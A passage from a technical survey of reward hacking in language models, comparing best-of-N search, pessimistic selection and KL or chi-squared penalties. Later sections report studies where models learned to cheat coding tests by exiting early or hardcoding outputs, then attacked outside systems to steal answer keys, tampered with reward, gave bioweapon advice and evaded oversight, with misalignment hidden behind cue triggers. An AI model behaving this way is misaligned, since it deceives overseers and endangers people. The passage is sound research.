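| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |

With OASST, best-of-N first raised accuracy, then reduced it below that of a single draw as N grew. Pessimism avoided the loss, but its gains were small because the scores contained little useful information. With ArmoRM, best-of-N did at least as well as pessimism, and much better with Mistral. Huang and colleagues examined one GSM8K prompt in detail and found that ArmoRM gave its highest scores to correct answers. A large search on that prompt could not select a wrong answer, so pessimism only made the search less effective.

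The comparison also gives pessimism an advantage, because Huang and colleagues report its results for the best β but fix N at 8,192 for best-of-N. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to the tasks, where every answer is either right or wrong. If the comparison policy picks evenly among the correct answers, its worst-case and average coverage are equal, and their theory predicts that tuned best-of-N will do nearly as well as possible. A test on open-ended chat could have shown a difference between the methods, but it had only 128 questions and was too noisy. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pessimism prevents a collapse when the reward model is weak and N is too large, but not that it beats a well-tuned best-of-N.

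### Judging by win rate

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is a reply to a paper that Block also co-wrote. Sriraman and Block start from the usual reliance on pairwise comparisons in chat. They measure success by win rate, the chance that a policy's response has a higher true reward than a fresh draw from the reference model, with ties counting half.

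The measure of the proxy's quality also changes from squared error to pairwise error, which is how often the proxy and the true reward rank two reference responses differently. Multiplying every proxy score by ten could greatly increase the squared error, but it leaves the pairwise error unchanged, as it should, because best-of-N would still select the same response.

Under these measures, the win-rate regret of best-of-N is at most about

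N · e · log(1/e) + (lost probability)

where e is the pairwise error. The second term is the probability that the comparison policy would lose if no response could be more than M times as likely as under the reference model, with M = N/log(1/e). A policy that always gives a good response in the example would lose nothing at M = 11 but about half its probability at M = 5. Sriraman and Block prove that no algorithm can improve on best-of-N with a tuned N by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. They also show that no method can use many fewer samples.

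Best-of-N can still hack the reward at large N. In the three-response example, the pairwise error is about 0.002, and the win rate of best-of-N against a single draw is 77 per cent at N = 10, 90 per cent at N = 50 and 35 per cent at N = 1,000. Sriraman and Block propose a variant that avoids this:

1. Draw N responses and rank them by proxy reward.
2. Keep the top N/M, rounding up.
3. Return one of these at random.

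The parameter M now controls how selective the search is, and N controls only how precisely it finds the top fraction. With M = 10 in the example, the search targets the top tenth of all possible responses, which contains 99 good responses for every exploit. The average true reward is about 0.97 at N = 1,000 and approaches 0.99 as N grows. The method is much simpler than InferenceTimePessimism because it doesn't estimate a cutoff or use rejection sampling. But M has to be chosen well. At M = 100, a tenth of the selected responses are exploits, and at M = 1,000, nearly all of them are.

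Both papers can be right because one measures regret in win rate and the other in average reward. Suppose one response in a thousand has a true reward of 1 and the others have rewards spread between 0 and 0.1. A policy that always returns a response from the top 1 per cent but misses the best one wins about 99 per cent of its comparisons, so it has almost no win-rate regret. Its average reward, however, is at most a tenth of what was available. The lower bound of Huang and colleagues relies on rare responses that greatly affect average reward but barely affect win rate. For right-or-wrong answers, the two measures are equivalent up to a constant factor, and both papers find tuned best-of-N close to optimal.

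A proxy can rank every pair of responses correctly even if its reward estimates are far off, and it can misrank many pairs despite a tiny squared error if most responses have nearly equal rewards. Sriraman and Block prove that a small pairwise error does not guarantee a high average reward. They also construct cases where InferenceTimePessimism, even with its best β, has many times the win-rate regret of their variant. These are worst cases, and the paper has no experiments showing how often similar cases arise.

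The choice of metric should depend on the application. Win rate suits casual chat, where a slightly better answer is usually only slightly more useful. It is a poor measure of medical advice, where one dangerous answer can outweigh many small improvements. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker when the opponent is not the reference model, because the first term of the bound grows by a factor of L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the reference model's. L could be extremely large when a small model is compared with a much stronger one.

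### Softer selection

Soft best-of-N sometimes passes over the highest-scoring sample, with β controlling how often, and this limits how far a large search can move. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, prove that its KL divergence from the reference model is at most

log( N / (1 + (N − 1) · exp(−R_max/β)) )

With R_max = 1 and β = 0.2, this divergence is at most 5, whereas the divergence of ordinary best-of-N can grow roughly as log N.

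Aminian and colleagues' regret bounds suggest when smoothing should help. The bound for best-of-N depends on the proxy's largest squared error on any response, however rare. The bound for soft best-of-N depends instead on an exponentially weighted average of the squared errors, which is smaller and approaches the ordinary MSE as β grows. But a larger β also increases another term in the bound, β times the logarithm of a coverage coefficient, because the policy favors the highest scores less strongly. They give a condition under which some β makes the overall bound smaller than the one for best-of-N.

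A smaller upper bound doesn't show that a method performs better. In the three-response example, the limiting bound for best-of-N is about 35, although regret can't exceed 1, and the soft best-of-N bounds I would compare it with are also above 1. The experiment is more informative. It used responses sampled from the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2 on prompts designed to expose safety problems, and another language model judged the results. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-N got worse at large N, and smoothing reduced the damage.

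In the example, the tilted distribution that soft best-of-N approaches has an average true reward of at most 0.947, at β of about 0.067, compared with 0.988 for the target of InferenceTimePessimism. The tilted distribution does worse because ordinary responses start out nine times as common as good ones, so the exponential has to be steep to make them rare. That steepness also gives an exploit about 4.5 times the weight of a good response. The linear rule in InferenceTimePessimism removes ordinary responses with its cutoff and gives an exploit only 1.25 times the weight of a good response. Huang and colleagues prove more generally that, for some problems, no β gives the tilted distribution the guarantee that InferenceTimePessimism has.

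### Hedging with a few true scores

If a developer can obtain some true scores, the natural approach is to measure where the true reward peaks and stop there. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) calls this point the hacking threshold and calls stopping there hedging. The paper compares reward hacking to the winner's curse at an auction, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

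Their method, HedgeTune, uses the same rank formula as BOND: the winner of best-of-N has rank u, between 0 and 1, with density N·u^(N−1). The method then takes these steps:

1. Collect responses with both proxy and true scores, and convert the proxy scores to ranks.
2. Use the density to write the average true reward as a function of N.
3. Find the N at which its derivative is zero.

For soft best-of-N, the search is over β instead. The derivative is zero when proxy rank and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses the method selects. Until then, higher-ranked responses tend to have higher true reward, so stronger selection helps.

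Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-N with N set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. Its only parameter is the mean of that Poisson distribution. It closely approximates the tilted distribution, and when the proxy scores are evenly spread, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the tilted distribution's at the same average proxy reward. Best-of-Poisson can therefore stand in for a range of tilted distributions without any training, but like them, it has to be tuned to avoid reward hacking.

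A threshold is easier to find if the average true reward has only one peak as selection gets stronger. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that this average either moves in one direction or turns exactly once, for any bounded true reward. The theorem is too general, as a counterexample shows. Suppose the true reward is 0.5 for the lowest 90 per cent of responses by proxy score, 1 for the next 9 per cent, 0 for the next 0.99 per cent and 1 for the top 0.01 per cent. Under best-of-N, the average true reward rises to 0.76 at N = 20, falls to 0.10 at N = 1,000 and rises again to almost 1 at N = 100,000. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-N if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition may be common, but a developer would have to check whether it holds.

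The first test of hedging used 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. The proxy was set equal to the true reward except among the highest-scoring responses, where the relationship was reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5 per cent, soft best-of-N with the best β achieved about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at sample sizes of about 50 or more.

A more realistic test used small reward models as proxies, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 preference pairs. A larger reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the preferences and served as the true reward. In some runs, a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Where hacking occurred, all three methods could stop near the peak of the true reward once tuned. Where the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, sampling from the reference model without selection worked best. The tuning used AlpacaRM's scores,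 so these results show what a developer can achieve with access to the true reward.

Rare exploits make the calibration harder. With the three-response prompt, an exploit appears in one response in 1,000, so a calibration set of 1,000 responses has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. HedgeTune would then estimate that the true reward keeps rising with N and would select the largest search available. True scores are much more useful if the developer collects them for the winners of large searches, because the exploit wins 63 per cent of searches with N = 1,000.

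### Adjusting caution to each prompt

A single setting can be too bold for one prompt and too cautious for another. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, try to choose the setting separately for each prompt from the proxy scores alone. Their method weights each response by

[1 + (α − 1) · r̂/β]^(1/(α−1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes the exponential one used in soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score. If β is 0.1, a response with a score of 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 0.9 when α is close to 1, 1.2 times when α is 1.5, and 1.1 times when α is 2.

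To choose α, Hsu and colleagues look at how the highest scores are spread:

1. Draw N responses and scale their proxy scores to between 0 and 1.
2. Take the top √N scores and use the Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extreme values, to compute a number κ. It is large when many responses score close to the maximum.
3. Set α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts.
4. Weight the responses by the formula above and pick one at random in proportion to the weights.

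They call a large κ a heavy tail, which can be confusing because the scores have a fixed maximum. In their model, the chance of a score above 0.9 is 0.01 per cent when κ is ¼, 10 per cent when κ is 1 and 56 per cent when κ is 4. Based on their analysis of regret bounds, they favour bold selection when κ is small, because high scores are rare and would seldom be selected with gentle weights. When κ is large, many responses have high scores, and they argue that the main risk is choosing among them based on the proxy's errors.

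Best-of-Tails was tested on three sets of mathematics and science questions and on AlpacaFarm, a chat benchmark, with up to 1,024 samples per prompt. With ordinary and soft best-of-N, true reward often peaked and then declined. With the pessimistic method, it stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher true reward than the pessimistic method and avoided the decline.

The comparison may be unfair to InferenceTimePessimism. Hsu and colleagues describe it as weighting responses in proportion to r̂, without subtracting a cutoff, but most of the algorithm's benefit comes from the cutoff. In the three-response example, weighting by the score alone gives an average true reward of 0.58, compared with 0.988 for Huang and colleagues' target. If the experiments used that formula, the early plateau is weak evidence about the original algorithm.

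Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than about 50 samples and can be misleading when scores form several clusters. More fundamentally, κ contains no information about the true reward. Best-of-Tails would treat two prompts with identical proxy scores the same way, even if the highest-scoring responses were excellent for one and worthless for the other.

### Where a particular prompt turns bad

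The N at which the true reward peaks depends on how common exploits are, and that can vary greatly between prompts. Suppose three prompts are like the original example except that exploits replace different numbers of good responses. The table gives the average true reward of best-of-N for each prompt, at the N that is best for each and at N = 1,000:

| N | Exploits 1 in 100 | Exploits 1 in 1,000 | Exploits 1 in 100,000 |
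|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 38 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 81 | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Someone running the search sees only the proxy scores. Even for the first prompt, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of 50 samples contains an exploit, in which case the scores look like those from the other prompts. When an exploit appears, it looks like an unusually good response. Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where overoptimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

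A developer can instead collect true scores on a set of test prompts and choose one N for all prompts. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, the best single N is 28, with an average true reward of 0.88. Choosing the best N for each prompt would raise that only to 0.90, so a single N works well when the test prompts resemble the ones users send.

Choosing N on test prompts can fail badly when those prompts differ from the ones the model later receives. If all the test prompts were of the third kind, the developer would choose N = 81. On a prompt of the first kind, search would then give an average true reward of 0.44, below the 0.54 from a single draw. Yet the average proxy reward would be higher on that prompt (0.96) than on the prompts where search works almost perfectly (0.90).

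## Reward hacking when the policy is trained

Training, like search, optimises against an imperfect scorer. Whether training exploits the scorer more than search does depends on how one measures the amount of optimisation. Unlike search, training also changes the policy's weights, so whatever the policy learns to do for reward persists and can affect its behaviour on other tasks.

### Search and training against the same proxy

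Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared the two approaches directly in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels would have been too expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of the true reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and they used most of these to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

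With both methods the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fitted the gold score well:

best-of-N: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and b sets how much hacking lowers it. Larger proxies had a smaller b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

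With a = 1 and b = 0.25 in both formulas (the fitted values differ), best-of-N would peak at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 samples, and reinforcement learning would peak at about 400. At equal divergence, then, training appears to produce far less reward hacking than search, but also far less improvement in the policy.

Gao and colleagues warn against relying much on divergence to compare methods, because a policy can move a long way from its starting point without changing its reward. Suppose the starting model makes each of ten harmless style choices one way half the time, and training makes it choose the same way every time. That adds 10 · log 2, or 6.9, to the divergence, about as much as best-of-2,800, without making the responses better or worse. Divergence is still useful for comparing two runs of the same method.

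Plotting the gold score against the proxy score instead made the two methods look much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold, but reached a higher peak gold score than best-of-N. This is one experiment with mostly default PPO settings and a simulated true reward, but it doesn't support the idea that training is inherently worse than best-of-N at the same proxy score.

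Training is more dangerous in practice because it can easily reach a larger divergence. Doubling N adds at most 0.7 to the divergence of best-of-N, which is only about 10 even with 60,000 samples. In the PPO runs, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A penalty for divergence stopped the policy earlier but did not raise the gold score at any given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

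Reward hacking also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines such methods, including DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit these methods, with half the error of a quadratic function of the divergence.

### How much optimisation the labels can support

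The fitted curves leave open how far a developer should go with a given number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, answer this for a simple model in which every possible response has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K, no method can raise the average true reward by more than

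σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The label term comes from a counting argument. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the learner has no information about the rest. The best of m draws from a bell curve is at most about σ√(2 log m) above the average, so even perfect use of the labels gains no more than that. Aouad and colleagues construct a method that comes within a constant factor of this limit. The gain therefore grows as the square root of log M or K, whichever is smaller.

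If the labels limit the gain, collecting more of them increases it slowly. A gain exactly proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, would rise by 40 per cent as M grew from 600 to 300,000, and by less than 3 per cent if M then doubled.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection achieved. A linear fit in √(log M) explained 97.0 to 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks. With noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold ranking, it explained 94.7 to 96.3 per cent.

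The evidence is strong for slow, roughly logarithmic growth but weaker for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as the square root with clean labels (99.0 per cent against 99.2) and slightly better with noisy ones. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. These fits concern only the number of labels, and they use the gold score to find each peak, which a developer without that score could not do.

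Instead of training a policy with reinforcement learning, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the 8,192 sampled responses to approximate the tilted distribution. The results were nearly the same as for best-of-N. But reweighting can't add responses to the pool, and a policy in training can drift towards responses that would never appear among 8,192 draws from the reference model. They leave tests with trained policies to future work.

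Their theory also does little to explain why the true reward falls when optimisation goes too far. The proxy in their construction is the average true reward given the labels, so raising it also raises the true reward on average, and extra divergence is useless but not harmful. Real reward models make systematic errors, and a policy that exploits those errors can end up worse than it started.

### A penalty that follows the proxy's error

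This can happen abruptly, as in the earlier three-response example, where the proxy rates a rare, worthless exploit slightly above a good response. If training reaches the exact optimum of the KL-penalised objective, the average true reward is about 0.95 at β = 0.07 and 0.005 at β = 0.01. Both values of β are within the usual range.

The KL penalty fails here because it grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. A policy that always gives a good response has a KL divergence of 2.3 from the reference model, and one that always gives the exploit has a divergence of 6.9. Switching to the exploit raises the proxy reward by 0.1, so the extra 4.6 in divergence prevents the switch only if β is above about 0.02. In χ² divergence, which InferenceTimePessimism uses for selection, the same two policies have values of about 4.6 and 500, so a β of 0.0002 is enough.

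Three of the researchers behind InferenceTimePessimism had already applied this idea to training. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose χPO, which changes one line of DPO. Where DPO uses log z, with z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), χPO uses

z + log z

The loss otherwise compares preferred and rejected responses as DPO does, but limits how large each difference can get. The new term z produces the χ² penalty. The logarithm has to stay because a pure χ² penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, in which case the algebra that lets DPO do without a reward model no longer works.

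This greatly limits how far the optimal policy can favour a response. With rewards between 0 and 1, the KL penalty lets a response become up to exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference model, while the combined penalty allows about 1 + 1/β times, up to a constant. At β = 0.05 these limits are 485 million and about 21. The table shows the optimum under each penalty for the three-response example:

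| β | True reward, KL penalty | Exploits, KL penalty | True reward, combined penalty | Exploits, combined penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 0.95 | 4% | 0.71 | 0.6% |
| 0.03 | 0.78 | 22% | 0.94 | 1.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 60% | 0.985 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 99.6% | 0.98 | 1.9% |
| 0.001 | 0 | 100% | 0.89 | 11% |

The combined penalty does somewhat better at its best, and it makes β much easier to choose. Keeping the true reward above 0.92 requires a β between about 0.05 and 0.09 with the KL penalty, but any β from about 0.0015 to 0.03 works with the combined penalty.

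Huang and colleagues prove that the regret of χPO against a comparison policy π* is at most about

√(C_avg(π*) · log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of labelled pairs and |Π| the number of policies under consideration. The bound leaves out a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It depends only on how well the reference model covers π*. The corresponding guarantees for DPO depend on how well the reference model covers every policy in the class, including ones that always give an exploit, because DPO may be misled into choosing one of those.

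The theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the labels reflect the true reward, so it covers errors from having too few labels but not systematic mistakes by the labellers. The penalty also doesn't prevent exploits that are common in the reference model's responses. If a tenth of those responses are flattery and the proxy scores flattery highest, the policy can always flatter with a coverage of only 10. The developer still has to tune β, because its optimal value depends on the coverage of π*, which is unknown.

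### When an exploration bonus works against caution

XPO, the exploration method from an earlier section, adds a bonus for moving probability away from the reference model's usual responses. Some cautious training methods instead add a fine-tuning term that makes those responses more likely. Huang and colleagues point out that the two terms differ only in sign. They find it surprising that the optimistic version has guarantees for general policy classes, while the cautious version can fail unless the class has a convexity property that language models lack.

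The right sign depends on where the next labels come from. In the three-response example, a bonus will eventually lead the policy to try the exploit, and the learner then compares it with an ordinary response. If people label the comparison according to the true reward, the exploit loses 62 per cent of the time under the Bradley–Terry model, and the policy learns to avoid it. If the fixed proxy labels it, the exploit wins 62 per cent of the time, so the comparisons tend to strengthen the mistake. The labels alone do not identify their source.

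An exploration bonus is therefore most harmful when the proxy is wrong about the same responses it is uncertain about. This is probably common, because a reward model is trained on few unusual responses.

A developer can reduce the conflict by using uncertainty only to decide which responses people should label. The Google DeepMind experiment did this with a simulated rater and added no uncertainty bonus to the policy updates. A more cautious developer might explore this way and then train the final policy with a χ² penalty. The guarantee for χPO wouldn't cover that directly, because it assumes that all the labelled responses come from the reference model.

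### From a hack to a habit

An exploit returned by best-of-N affects only one answer, but a policy that earns reward with an exploit during training becomes more likely to use it again. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would normally fail. The model could pass by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. In the runs where the model discovered these tricks, its cheating rate reached almost 100 per cent.

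The policy then keeps hacking, because GRPO provides no training signal when all the responses in a batch succeed or all fail. More training in the same environment can't remove the hack, and the policy now makes too few honest attempts for training to reinforce them instead.

The greater concern is that learning the hack may also change how the model behaves on other tasks. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. Jose and Stastny report that MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found this in 2025 after training models with reinforcement learning in coding environments that could be exploited. The models went on to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users.

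Jose and Stastny reproduced the effect in their own environment, with five training runs per condition. They averaged ten measures of misalignment. Eight came from an automated auditor that put the model through 101 conversations, and two came from simulated workplaces, including one where the model could frame a colleague for a compliance violation. Misalignment rose as the policy learned to cheat but not in runs where it never learned to, which is good evidence that the hacking caused the rise, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

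In a larger experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models in 80 of the company's production training environments that it knew to be exploitable. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, they regard this as a plausible picture of an ordinary training run without serious efforts to prevent hacking. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked outside infrastructure to steal an answer key, even after describing the target as real. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack. The trained model was also willing to tamper with its own reward, and to satisfy a grader, it gave advice on making biological weapons. In both of Anthropic's studies, the trained models also tried to evade oversight.

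However, the Opus-class model appeared aligned when there was no clear grader to satisfy. Qi and colleagues found no sign of self-preservation or of reward-seeking beyond the current task. The model's reasoning was full of references to satisfying the grader or getting a high score. It seems to have learned to pursue high scores with few limits, rather than to have become generally malicious.

The distinction matters for testing because a broadly misaligned model should show it in ordinary conversation, while one that misbehaves only to raise its score can pass most safety tests and still do serious damage in an agentic task. Qi and colleagues report that their model's misalignment was very hard to detect with normal behavioural evaluations. They tentatively suggest that reward hacking in training contributed to recent incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems. Anthropic acknowledges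 that its pre-release checks did not reveal misalignment that severe.

### How long a learned hack lasts

A developer who finds such a habit might train the model further on good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that this can hide the problem without removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on code with undisclosed security flaws, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. The models could then answer standard test questions acceptably but still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues related to code.

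Mixing good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. The cue in this experiment was an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, and the questions had nothing to do with programming:

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, with cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

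The figures are the share of misaligned answers. Even 5 per cent insecure code left some misalignment in the presence of the cue.

The trigger can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were safe and contained no fish. None of the model's answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

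These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, mostly on text from other sources, so the effects may be smaller when a policy learns a hack by reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues found less conditional misalignment when the model trained on its own responses or on examples with written reasoning, though some remained. Developers should therefore test a repaired model with prompts that resemble the environments where it learned to cheat.

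### Refreshing the reward model

It may be better to prevent the hack, for example by continuing to collect labels on the policy's latest responses. Suppose training in the three-response example has reached the KL optimum at β = 0.02, where 60 per cent of responses are exploits. Labelling a hundred of these responses would cover about 60 exploits, whereas labelling a hundred from the reference model would have only a 10 per cent chance of covering any.

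Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover an equal part of the distance d, with a new reward model every time, the gold score becomes

d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

This is k times the score of a single round of length d/k. Four rounds would therefore quadruple the highest achievable score, at four times the distance. The score can't keep growing this way indefinitely, and Gao and colleagues expect the formula to fail for very short rounds. The formula also assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last in the region the policy has reached. Refreshing the reward model does not help with random errors in the scores, which make any method favour some responses that scored too high by chance.

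Reward hacking also depends on whether the policy restarts from its original weights. Asghari and colleagues describe a periodic method that collects 25,600 labels on the current policy's responses, fits the reward model to all the labels so far, and retrains the policy from its original weights. A habit learned from an early, faulty reward model would not carry over directly. Shorter periods give better results but require retraining more often, so the researchers' preferred algorithms update a single policy continuously. This saves a lot of computation, but the policy then has to unlearn any hack it picks up.

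### Better verifiers and different prompts

When a program checks the answers, the most direct remedy is to fix the program. Jose and Stastny ran the same training with the loopholes closed, and misalignment did not increase. Anthropic says it is fixing or removing environments that reward misbehaviour, but it expects hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance, presumably because more capable models find loopholes that the designers missed. Tasks with no legitimate solution deserve particular attention because only cheating earns a reward on them.

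Developers who use inoculation prompting assume that some hacking will happen and try to keep it from generalizing to other rule-breaking. During training, they tell the model in the prompt that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The idea is that a well-behaved assistant could cheat with permission, so rewarding the cheating is less likely to teach the model to break rules in general. They remove the instruction at deployment.

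In Jose and Stastny's experiment, policies trained with these prompts still learned to cheat but were about as aligned as policies that never learned to. They report that using such prompts was also the most reliable remedy in Anthropic's 2025 study. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the cheating itself depended on the prompt. Two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters exploited a loophole almost every time during training, when the prompt hinted at it, and almost never once the hint was removed.

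This is encouraging, but the policy has still learned the hack, and a suitable prompt can trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues found that a prompt resembling the inoculation instruction could bring out misaligned behaviour well beyond the original training examples, even when the new prompt meant the opposite. The policy can also learn the hack faster when it is given permission to hack. Jose and Stastny note that another replication found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompts, so the method may not work for every model.

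They also tested whether a developer could inoculate a model in advance, which would be useful if someone else trained it later. They generated about 56,000 documents that describe reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments, and fine-tuned the model on them. It then spoke favourably of reward hacking, even under hostile questioning. But after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than the models without this preparation. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five ordinary runs.

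The same technique did work for a new association. Documents linking reward hacking to consequentialist ethics led the model to give more consequentialist answers once it had learned to hack. Jose and Stastny conclude that the documents could create a new link but could not override the one between cheating and bad character that the model had learned in pre-training. This explanation fits their results, though they tested only one base model and a fairly small set of documents. A model's answers about hacking poorly predict how it will change after it learns to hack.

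*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes a related method that labels each training example with how it was evaluated. This method tries to teach the model how feedback of different quality relates to what people want, whereas inoculation tries to keep flawed feedback from affecting the model's behavior in deployment. So far, the new method has been tested only in two small proof-of-concept experiments.

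### What a fixed model avoids

A system that only searches keeps the same weights however often the scorer rewards an exploit, so a hack in coding tasks can't change how the system behaves in conversation.

A model with fixed weights may still use hacks it learned in earlier training, and search can make them much more common in the responses it returns. Suppose a model cheats in 5 per cent of its attempts at a programming task that no honest attempt can pass. With 16 attempts, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one cheats. Search will then return a cheating attempt because only those pass, and the user will receive a faulty program even though the weights have not changed.

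Search also stops being separate from training once someone builds a data set from the selected responses. In the three-response example, best-of-50 has an average true reward of 0.95, close to the best it can achieve, yet 5 per cent of the responses it returns are exploits. The smallest share of insecure code that left GPT models misaligned in the presence of a cue was also 5 per cent. An answer with an invented source may be less harmful as training data than deliberately insecure code, but Jose and Stastny cite other work in which demonstrations of reward hacking were enough to cause emergent misalignment. A developer who plans to train on search results therefore needs to filter them strictly even when their average quality is high.
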